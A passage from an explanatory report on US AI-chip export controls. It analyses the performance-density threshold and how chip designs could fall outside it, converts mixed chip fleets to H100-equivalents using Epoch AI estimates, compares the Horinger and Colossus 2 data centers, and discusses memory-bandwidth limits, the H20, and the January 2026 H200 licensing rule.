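| One large, slow die | just under 2,400 | 750 | 6.6 | 4,950 |
| One small, fast die | just under 1,600 | 82 | 9.9 | 814 |

#### What the extra silicon costs

With the H100's technology, the circuits for a TPP of 2,400 would fit on 123 mm², but the manufacturer has to use about six times that area to stay outside the rule. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds roughly 510 of the smaller dies but only 70 of the larger ones. Assuming a finished wafer costs $20,000, the silicon costs about $290 for each larger die and $40 for each smaller one. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect, but a chip that needs only a sixth of its arithmetic circuits can often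 work without the damaged ones.

An extra $250 is not much for a data-center AI chip, which usually sells for thousands of dollars. The lost production probably matters more. A wafer of H100s has a total TPP of about 1 million, before defects, while a wafer of 750 mm² chips just under the threshold has less than 170,000. If advanced wafers are scarce, the manufacturer can make fewer H100s for each wafer it uses for slow chips.

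The buyer also faces higher costs, because matching 1,000 H100s takes about 6,600 of the slow chips, and each needs its own package, memory, board space and network links. The density test therefore makes the workaround more expensive but does not prevent it.

Adding area may be cheaper with an older manufacturing process. A chip with a TPP of 2,390 on a 400 mm² die has a density of 5.98, which puts it in paragraph a. If the manufacturer moved some of the chip's memory and communication circuits to a second die of 350 mm², made at 16 nanometers, the density would fall to 3.19 and the chip would be outside the rule. BIS might object if the second die did nothing useful, but chipmakers commonly split chips this way, and the definition counts "all die area of logic dies" that use non-planar transistors.

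#### Small chips

The density parameter only partly blocks the workaround of buying many small chips. It rules out chips with a quarter of an H100's performance and area, but not chips with a tenth, and ten of those use no more silicon in total than one H100. BIS therefore overstated the parameter's effect when it wrote in 2023 that it "prevents" the workaround.

Small chips do have practical disadvantages. Ten chips need ten packages, and data that would move across a single large die has to travel over slower links between them. A small die also has less room along its edges for connections to memory. These engineering problems may ease as packaging and networking improve.

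The rule still needs a minimum TPP. An efficient 60 mm² chip for a camera or a car could have a TPP of 400 and a density of 6.7, above the strictest threshold. If BIS had lowered the minimum from 1,600, the entry would have covered more chips of little use for training large models.

### How better manufacturing changes the test

NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 have dies of almost the same size, but performance density rose from 2.5 to 6.0 to 19.4, nearly eightfold in five years. Much of the increase came from smaller transistors. The B200 uses a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process. If each of its two dies is as large as a single exposure allows, its density is about 21, slightly higher than the H100's.

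Chip design also affects performance density. The B300 uses the same manufacturing process as the B200, but its density is about 50% higher because it is faster at 4-bit calculations.

Fixed thresholds affect the two workarounds differently as technology improves. A large, slow chip with a TPP of just under 2,400 will always need 750 mm², so it wastes more of the silicon's potential with each generation. Such a chip would have wasted none in 2017, since the V100's density was below 3.2. A small chip with a TPP of just under 1,600, which the density test leaves open, needs less area over time and so becomes cheaper. It would take up about 650 mm² at the V100's density, 265 mm² at the A100's and 82 mm² at the H100's.

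When a commenter on the 2022 rule argued that the controls needed regular review, BIS replied that it would make changes as warranted, including to parameters that might need to be reevaluated over time. A density threshold needs such review more than most parameters do, because ordinary progress in manufacturing will eventually push even modest data-center chips over it. But if BIS raised the threshold to keep pace, each revision would allow faster chips.

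### Checking a chip's density

Some companies had complained about complexity even before BIS added the density test. A commenter on the 2022 rule argued that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that many smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, though its new TPP formula simplified the calculations. The density test also requires exporters to find out the area of the logic dies and the type of transistor, and data sheets often give neither.

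A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, knows the area of each die and the process it used, but often has to rely on the customer for the TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that it can be hard to work out a chip's performance from the design file, and that contracts may forbid the foundry from analyzing the file.

In 2023, BIS told foundries that, as a rule of thumb, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needs a license, whatever the customer says about its performance. The agency later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the thresholds in 3A090. For example, the H100 has 80 billion transistors, but a chip built to the same design would need only about 8 billion to reach a TPP of 1,600 and fall under paragraph a.

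Packaging makes the foundry's task harder still, because another company may later combine dies without the foundry ever learning of it. A die with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 150 mm² has a density of 10, but its TPP is too low for the density test to apply. If the other company puts two of these dies in one package, the density is still 10 but the TPP is 3,000, so the package falls under paragraph a.

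Many commenters had asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip is below the thresholds. BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under paragraph a and are meant for data centers. The rule provides ways to overcome this presumption, for instance if BIS has approved the chip's designer. PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026) reports that designers have until the end of 2026 to apply for this approval. BIS argued that process generation and transistor count are better suited to checking chips, because a foundry can verify the first immediately and the second with the packaging company's help.

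Density remains part of the legal definition, but foundries increasingly have to work with these cruder measures. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they or their parent companies are in certain countries. Days later, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped deliveries to Chinese designers, who now have to prove that their chips comply, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). The rule covers processes as old as 16 and 14 nanometers, so it also affects chips for phones, televisions and cars, most of which are unrelated to training AI models.

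### Why density cannot measure a stock

Like speed per watt, density is a ratio, so a million H100s have the same density as one. Adding up densities does not measure total processing either. If an H100 were divided into ten equal parts, their densities would add up to 194, ten times that of the whole chip, although together they would perform the same number of operations.

Density can still determine which chips a limit applies to, even when the limit is measured in TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million in aggregate TPP, but the requirement covers only chips and computers that the export-control list classifies as advanced, mainly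 through 3A090.

Suppose a data center wants to serve such companies with 10,000 chips, each with a TPP of 2,390. Their aggregate TPP is 23.9 million, almost twice the limit. If each chip has 740 mm² of logic, its density is 3.23, and an exporter who knows of the plan needs a license. If each has 760 mm², its density is 3.14, and the requirement does not apply to any of them, even though the data center would have the same computing power.

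A cap on aggregate TPP would not need a density test if it counted every chip, because splitting an H100 into ten smaller chips leaves the total unchanged. But inspectors cannot count every phone and laptop, so a practical cap would probably ignore chips below some minimum TPP. If that minimum were 1,600, someone with 10,000 chips, each with a tenth of an H100's TPP, would declare a total of zero despite having the computing power of 1,000 H100s.

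## H100-equivalents: how analysts convert a mixed fleet

Analysts who estimate how much AI computing power exists try to count every data-center AI chip, whatever its TPP or density. They usually give the result in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of NVIDIA H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. Many published figures come from Epoch AI, which prefers a reference chip because it is more intuitive than a total in operations per second. One million H100e is about 2 × 10^21 operations per second.

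Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 TFLOP/s. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 TFLOP/s, so each one counts as 1,299 / 1,979 = 0.66 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI then multiplies by the number of chips, so a million Trainium2s count as 660,000 H100e.

For older chips that do not support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed instead. NVIDIA's V100 would count as 125 / 1,979 = 0.06 H100e, half of what it would get by TPP.

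Epoch AI accepts 8-bit integer speeds as well as 8-bit floating-point speeds. This matters for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, whose 8-bit ratings are for integers. If these chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode, an analyst who accepted only floating-point speeds would use their 16-bit speeds, and each chip would count for about half as much.

### Estimating how many chips exist

The division is easy, but the number of chips is hard to find because manufacturers rarely publish it. Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate this number for almost every manufacturer.

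NVIDIA reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter and usually comments on which chips are selling. Epoch AI splits the revenue between chip types and divides each part by an estimated price. It estimated that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the numbers outside China at 4 million and 3 million, so the estimates were about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for the newer one. The errors partly cancel in the total. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip, Epoch AI's estimates give 10.7 million H100e and Huang's numbers give 11.6 million.

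Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. An analyst who took this as the number of packages would have overcounted by 7.6 million H100e.

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. Its main supplier, the chip designer Broadcom, had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of this came from custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that share, or about $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000.

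The mix of TPU models is uncertain too. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the older TPUv6e or 1 million TPUv7s. Epoch AI bases the split largely on conversations with experts. A mistake in the split affects the H100e total less than it affects the chip count, since the cheaper chips are also slower.

Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from satellite images of two data centers that serve Anthropic, and from assumptions about what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. The estimate, published in January 2026, was 2.5 million chips. A month later Amazon announced that "over 1.4 million" had been delivered, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. The correction removed more than 700,000 H100e from the world total, about as much as Epoch AI attributes to all the AI chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025.

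Other estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI settled on 800,000, giving more weight to SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis' work is far more detailed. Epoch suspects that the government figure covers only chips made entirely in China, and Huawei long relied on dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the supply of those dies at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C.

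Epoch AI converts Huawei's 2025 output to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure for total output would convert to at most about 160,000 H100e. The interval therefore reflects Epoch AI's confidence in SemiAnalysis more than the disagreement between sources.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, has the opposite problem. Its annual report gives the number of chips it sold in 2025, and about 110,000 of them were its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. But nobody outside the company seems sure how fast that chip is. Epoch AI uses a reported 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes the chip equal to 0.26 H100e. Another report gives 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which would make it equal to 0.35 H100e if the speed doubles at 8 bits.

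Most of Epoch AI's intervals span a factor of about two. The database's overview describes the estimates for NVIDIA as the most reliable and those for Amazon as the least. Amazon has now disclosed its main number, so the least reliable counts are probably those for Google, which has disclosed nothing comparable, and Huawei, for which the sources differ by a factor of four.

### The world total and its growth

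At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's total was a little over 15 million H100e. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* located about 2.5 million H100e in 13 large US data centers. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put the total at 20.2 million by March 31, 2026. Not all of the increase came from new chips, because the NVIDIA revenue data behind the earlier estimates ended in October 2025.

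Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of the total. Amazon's Trainium2 chips add about 0.9 million and Huawei's 2024 and 2025 chips about 0.7 million, which leaves about 5 million for Google and AMD combined. Most of that is presumably Google's, because AMD's AI chips brought in only about $5 billion in 2024.

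Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A summary of that analysis, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the annual factor. More recent data point to slower growth. The capacity sold per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You. Epoch AI put that factor at roughly 6 for 2023, the year of the H100 boom. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to that rate as well.

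The slowdown may be temporary, because NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. When it does, the growth rate will depend heavily on the bit width, because a Rubin counts for more than twice as much at 8 bits as at 16. Measured performance can grow at a different rate again. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew by that factor while 8-bit speed grew 2.6×.

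### One fleet under three conventions

Epoch AI now compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but its October 2024 estimate used 16-bit speed, as did Pilz and colleagues in 2025. Epoch changed its method because developers were moving to 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has since adopted the 8-bit method to estimate China's stock. Other analysts divide a chip's TPP by the H100's.

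The table below converts a fleet of 4,000 chips, 1,000 of each type, under all three conventions. The last row adds 1,000 Rubins. For the 910C, the table uses the 0.76 H100e that Epoch AI derives from Huawei's disclosures. The 16-bit and TPP entries for the 910C and the TPUv7 assume that these chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits.

| Chips | H100e by 16-bit speed | H100e by 8-bit speed | H100e by TPP |
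|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 NVIDIA H100 | 1,000 (16%) | 1,000 (16%) | 1,000 (13%) |
| 1,000 NVIDIA B300 | 2,270 (36%) | 2,270 (36%) | 3,410 (46%) |
| 1,000 Google TPUv7 | 2,300 (36%) | 2,300 (36%) | 2,300 (31%) |
| 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C | 760 (12%) | 760 (12%) | 760 (10%) |
| **Total** | **6,330** | **6,330** | **7,470** |
| **Total with 1,000 Rubins** | **10,370** | **15,170** | **16,310** |

Without the Rubins, converting the fleet by 16-bit or 8-bit speed gives the same total. Converting by TPP gives a total 18% higher, entirely because of the B300's fast 4-bit mode. This raises NVIDIA's share from 52% to 59% and lowers Google's and Huawei's shares, although Google's and Huawei's chips count for as much as before.

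With the Rubins, the 8-bit total is 46% higher than the 16-bit total, and using TPP adds only another 8%. An old estimate in 16-bit H100e was therefore comparable to a new one in 8-bit H100e as long as the fleet consisted of chips like the H100 and B300, but it won't be once Rubins make up a large part of the fleet.

The choice of reference chip matters much less. Using the B300 instead of the H100 would divide every 8-bit figure by 2.27 and leave all the shares unchanged. But the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it could not serve as the reference for comparing chips by 4-bit speed.

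A chip can have two conversion factors even under a single convention. NVIDIA rates Blackwell chips higher in racks than on boards, so the B300, measured by 8-bit speed, counts as 2.27 H100e on a board and 2.53 in a rack. Epoch AI uses the higher figure because most of these chips go into racks.

### Wrong counts and wrong factors

An estimate in H100e can be wrong because the chip count or the conversion factor is wrong. Better sales data would fix only errors in the chip count. The next table compares the two kinds of error for the four largest sources of uncertainty.

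| Designer | Spread in the number of chips | Spread in H100e per chip | Larger source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Model within 8% (Hopper) and 15% (Blackwell) of disclosed sales | B300: 2.3 to 3.8; Rubin: 4.0 to 8.8 | Factor, for the newest chips |
| Google | TPUv7 price estimates from $8,000 to $14,700 | TPUv7: about 2.3 | Number |
| Amazon | First Trainium2 estimate 1.8 times the disclosed number | Trainium2: about 0.66 | Number |
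| Huawei | 200,000 to 805,000 chips in 2025 | 910B: 0.28 to 0.40; 910C: 0.76 to 0.81 | Number |

*Hopper is the generation of the H100 and H200. The upper figure for the B300 is its TPP ratio in a rack.*

For NVIDIA, the errors from the conversion factor and the sales estimate were still about equal in October 2025. Switching from 8-bit speed to TPP would have raised Epoch AI's total for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips by 11%, from 10.7 to 11.9 million H100e, while the sales model was about 8% below the total implied by Huang's numbers. The conversion factor now matters more, because the B300 accounted for only 0.94 million of the 6.8 million chips sold by then and has since been replacing the B200.

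The conversion factors for Huawei's chips are uncertain because published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, and Epoch AI had to assume the 910C's 8-bit speed when it built its sales model. Accepting only floating-point speeds might halve both factors. The sales estimates differ by more than that, about fourfold.

Amazon's main number is now probably accurate to within about 10%, but the counts of its other chips are still uncertain. Epoch AI leaves out the new Trainium3 for lack of data and estimates that 200,000 to 1 million of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were made in 2024. Each of these older chips has about 30% of a Trainium2's speed, so even a million would add only 200,000 H100e.

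### Sold, installed, owned and used

Epoch AI counts the chips that manufacturers have sold or delivered, without subtracting those that have failed or been retired. This makes little difference while sales grow quickly. If the cumulative total triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only 1/27 of it, or about 4%. If growth slowed to 30% a year, they would eventually make up 46%. Since AI chips probably last three to six years, a cumulative count would then badly overstate the number in use. A cap that stopped the stock from growing would cause the same problem.

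Chips waiting for installation matter more today. In its work on AI developers, Epoch AI assumes that chips are first used between half a quarter and two quarters after NVIDIA sells them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, a one-quarter delay means that 24% of the computing power sold so far is not yet running, with 13% for the shortest delay and 42% for the longest.

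Outsiders can confirm only part of the total by looking at data centers. In March 2026, the sites that Epoch AI tracks had 5.2 million H100e in operation, 26% of the world total. By September, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the total, according to its *AI data centers*. Some of the remaining chips are presumably in smaller data centers, and some in warehouses.

The sales database also omits several chip designers, including Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Meta. Meta has installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Epoch AI thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The database also leaves out gaming GPUs, although people use some of them for AI.

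Epoch AI estimates separately who owns the chips and who uses them, and the two can differ completely. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the capacity of that Memphis data center at 276,000 H100e. SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, owns the chips, but Anthropic has used all of them under an agreement signed in May 2026. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so these two leading developers would hardly appear in a ranking of owners.

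OpenAI's usage is easier to estimate than most because the company has disclosed that its computing needed 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 H100e. A Blackwell chip in a rack draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of these supports about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases follow NVIDIA's sales mix and estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services is 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000 H100e.

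Estimates for other developers are based on less evidence. The estimate for Anthropic, more than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, relies on a power capacity figure from a memo that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wrote for investors. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the most uncertain because both labs use part of a much larger company's computing power, and outsiders do not know exactly how much.

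Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this computing in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out of OpenAI's because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. This choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026, Epoch AI used H100-equivalents to compare Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. They attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls, so the estimate is relevant to the debate about whether those controls work.

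Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at Horinger, which nobody has counted, from satellite images of the buildings' cooling equipment. They calculated how much heat the equipment can remove, which gave them 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings, three of which were in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows for partly empty racks, with about 76% in use, and estimates 170 megawatts for the three operating buildings. Cottier and Bye then assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave them 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e.

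There is firmer evidence for the number of chips at Colossus 2. SpaceX reported several large clusters in its IPO filing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* checks them against images of the site's cooling and power equipment. The clusters contain a total of 110,000 B200s and 330,000 B300s, all in racks. At 2.53 H100e per chip, they come to 1.11 million H100e.

| Measure | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
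|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 26% |
| Power for computing equipment (MW) | 170 | 946 | 18% |
| H100e by 8-bit speed | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| H100e by TPP | 81,000 | about 1,530,000 | 5% |

*The TPP row assumes that the Ascend chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.*

Most of the gap between 26% and 7% exists because a Blackwell chip in a rack has more than three times the 8-bit speed of a 910C. The drop from 7% to 5% comes from the B300's 4-bit mode and matters only to developers who use 4-bit numbers.

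The number of Huawei chips is a bigger source of uncertainty than the unit. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3% to 13% of the estimate for Colossus 2, so their statement that the site has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity is likely but not certain. It is much more certain that the gap is large, because Colossus 2 would still be almost eight times as large at the top of the interval.

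A comparison of two sites is also weak evidence of the two countries' total computing power. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs, about nine times the number Cottier and Bye attribute to Horinger. Two other Chinese data centers may also be slightly larger than Horinger.

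## Adding memory to the count

TPP and the usual H100-equivalent both leave out memory, so they rate the H200 the same as the H100, although the H200 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. This omission affects a forecast in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* by Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They forecast that, without chip exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 exports would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The forecast would be the same for H100 exports because it counts only processing speed, even though they describe memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck when chips run finished models.

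### The roofline model

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a job:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. A job is memory-bound if this number is so low that the arithmetic circuits sit idle until data arrives, and compute-bound if it is high enough to keep them always busy. The boundary is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, this is 1,979 / 3.35 = 591 operations per byte for the H100 and 296 / 4 = 74 for the H20. The boundary varies with the bit width and the version of the chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at about 214 for the H100 NVL at 16 bits.

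An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token. Generating text for one conversation therefore involves 2 operations per byte read from memory. If the chip generates text for 16 conversations together, it uses each weight 16 times per read, which makes 32 operations per byte. Processing a 4,000-token prompt involves 8,000 operations per byte.

| Job | Operations per byte | H100 (TFLOP/s) | H20 (TFLOP/s) | H20 relative to H100 |
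|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for 1 conversation | 2 | 6.7 | 8 | 1.19 |
| Text for 16 conversations | 32 | 107 | 128 | 1.19 |
| Text for 128 conversations | 256 | 858 | 296 | 0.35 |
| Reading a 4,000-token prompt | 8,000 | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |

*Attainable speeds at 8 bits, counting only the reading of weights.*

Reading the prompt is compute-bound. The H100's memory could supply data for 3.35 TB/s × 8,000 operations per byte = 26,800 TFLOP/s, far above the chip's peak of 1,979, so the chip runs at its peak. Generating text for one conversation is memory-bound, because the memory supplies data for only 3.35 TB/s × 2 operations per byte = 6.7 TFLOP/s, about 0.3% of the peak. The H20 is faster than the H100 up to about 88 operations per byte, or 44 simultaneous conversations. In practice it stays faster for somewhat more conversations than that, because the chip must also read each conversation's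 stored text separately.

Most requests involve both reading a prompt and writing an answer. For a single conversation with a 70-billion-weight model and a 4,000-token prompt, the H20 takes 1.6 seconds longer to read the prompt but then saves 3.4 milliseconds on each token it writes, so it catches up after about 470 tokens. The H20 is therefore better suited to models that write long chains of reasoning than to those that read a long document and give a short answer.

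The roofline model gives an upper limit on speed, and real programs can fall well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion weights generating text for one conversation at a time. The H100 reached 19 to 31% of the speed its memory bandwidth would allow, while the L4, an NVIDIA chip with much slower memory, reached 35 to 81%. Comparing bandwidths can therefore exaggerate the advantage of the chip with faster memory, at least for small models. Larger models may come closer to the limit, because each read takes longer and any fixed delays matter less.

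### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 around export rules that did not count memory. SemiAnalysis described the chip in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), weeks after BIS published its October 2023 thresholds. The H20's TPP of 2,368 and low performance density kept it just outside those thresholds, but it had 20% more memory capacity and 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100.

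Patel and colleagues wrote that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives it 20% more tokens per second at peak and 25% less delay between tokens for small batches. The Institute for Progress also uses the 20% figure in *The H20 Problem*. These findings may not be independent, and Patel and colleagues published theirs before mass production, so it could be a projection from the specifications. A 20% advantage is plausible for memory-bound jobs because it nearly matches the difference in bandwidth. The 25% reduction in delay is harder to explain, since 19% more bandwidth would shorten each read by only 16%.

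By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, which called the order over six times the size of xAI's Colossus. That is true of the number of chips, but 1.3 million H20s have the same total 8-bit speed as only about 194,000 H100s, roughly matching the 200,000 H100s and H200s that Colossus had in June 2025. The order's total memory bandwidth was about seven times that of the June 2025 fleet.

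#### The license requirement of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported in April that AMD's MI308 now needed a license too.

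NVIDIA's filing gives no numbers, but Intel gave some to its Chinese customers. The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, lists three tests. A chip needs a license if it meets any of them:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more (DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it)
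- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 GB/s or more

The same three figures appear in the GAIN AI Act, a chip export bill published by the Senate Banking Committee, and in a later bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4456, so Intel's figures were very likely right. The thresholds are also much lower than NVIDIA's description suggests, as the H20 has almost three times the required memory bandwidth. Its 900 GB/s links to other chips would not have been enough to meet the thresholds on their own.

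NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the requirement was imposed, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). In August the Trump administration announced a plan to allow some sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, but at the end of that month no regulation had put it into effect (Fortune, 2025). The government granted some licenses that August. Sales under them brought in about $60 million, according to NVIDIA's annual report, little more than 1% of H20 sales in the earlier quarter.

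### The rule of January 2026

In December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The agency reviews applications to export a chip from the US to users in China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes that it will refuse applications for chips at or above either limit, for shipments from third countries, and for sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

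Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data can move between the chip and all its DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board. The exporter can leave out bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices, but only if that bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer cannot avoid both counts by moving the memory farther away.

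The definition leaves out SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. A model held entirely in SRAM, perhaps spread over many chips, could generate text very quickly even if each chip had a DRAM bandwidth of zero.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 75% | 3,350 | 52% |
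| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 7,700 | 118% |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 140,000 | 667% | 19,200 | 295% |

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it appears to have set the limits just above the MI325X. Tom's Hardware describes the rule as a narrow route for these two products and slower ones. So far, every chip in the table that meets the TPP limit also meets the memory limit. The memory limit would matter if AMD put faster memory on the MI325X, but according to its summary, the rule covers only chips already on sale in the US in January 2026, and exporters must explain any change in specifications since launch.

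Bit width can still determine whether a chip exceeds the TPP limit. The B30A, a half-size version of the B300 that NVIDIA had hoped to sell to China, has a TPP of about 27,000 if it has half the B300's speed, which puts it over the limit. Counting only its 8-bit speed would give 18,000, which is under the limit. Its memory bandwidth is well within the separate bandwidth limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 has 20% more bandwidth.

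#### Conditions for a license

A chip below both limits only qualifies for review. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them
- the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and the recipient has adequate physical security
- the recipient checks its customers, and the exporter has listed any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries

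The House Select Committee on China (2026) warned in a letter that a global DRAM shortage might make the supply condition impossible to meet. The H200 competes with newer chips for memory and manufacturing capacity. The Institute for Progress estimates that each exported H200 displaces B200 production with 1.7 times the H200's processing performance.

#### The 50% ratio

The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may be at most 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the US. Shipments count from the date the product first went on sale in the US. Since every unit of a product has the same TPP, the exporter can send one chip to China for every two sold in the US. If US customers had bought 1 million H200s, the limit for China would be 500,000. The ratio also limits total memory bandwidth to 50% of the US total, without a separate calculation.

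This limits each product, not China's total stock. The H200 and the MI325X have separate allowances, and each grows with US sales of that chip. Once US customers move on to newer chips, the older product's allowance stops growing but does not shrink.

#### Laboratory tests

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the US. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US, carry out the tests there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample of its own choosing. It must confirm that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared.

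Memory capacity is easier to confirm than TPP. A simple speed test cannot fully confirm a chip's TPP, because real programs run below the chip's peak. A chip with a peak 10% above the declared value could still produce test results below that value. To rule this out, a laboratory would also need to check the clock speed and the number of active circuits.

The tests also mean that H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must go through the US before reaching China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports a 25% tariff when the chips enter the US.

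#### Exports under the rule

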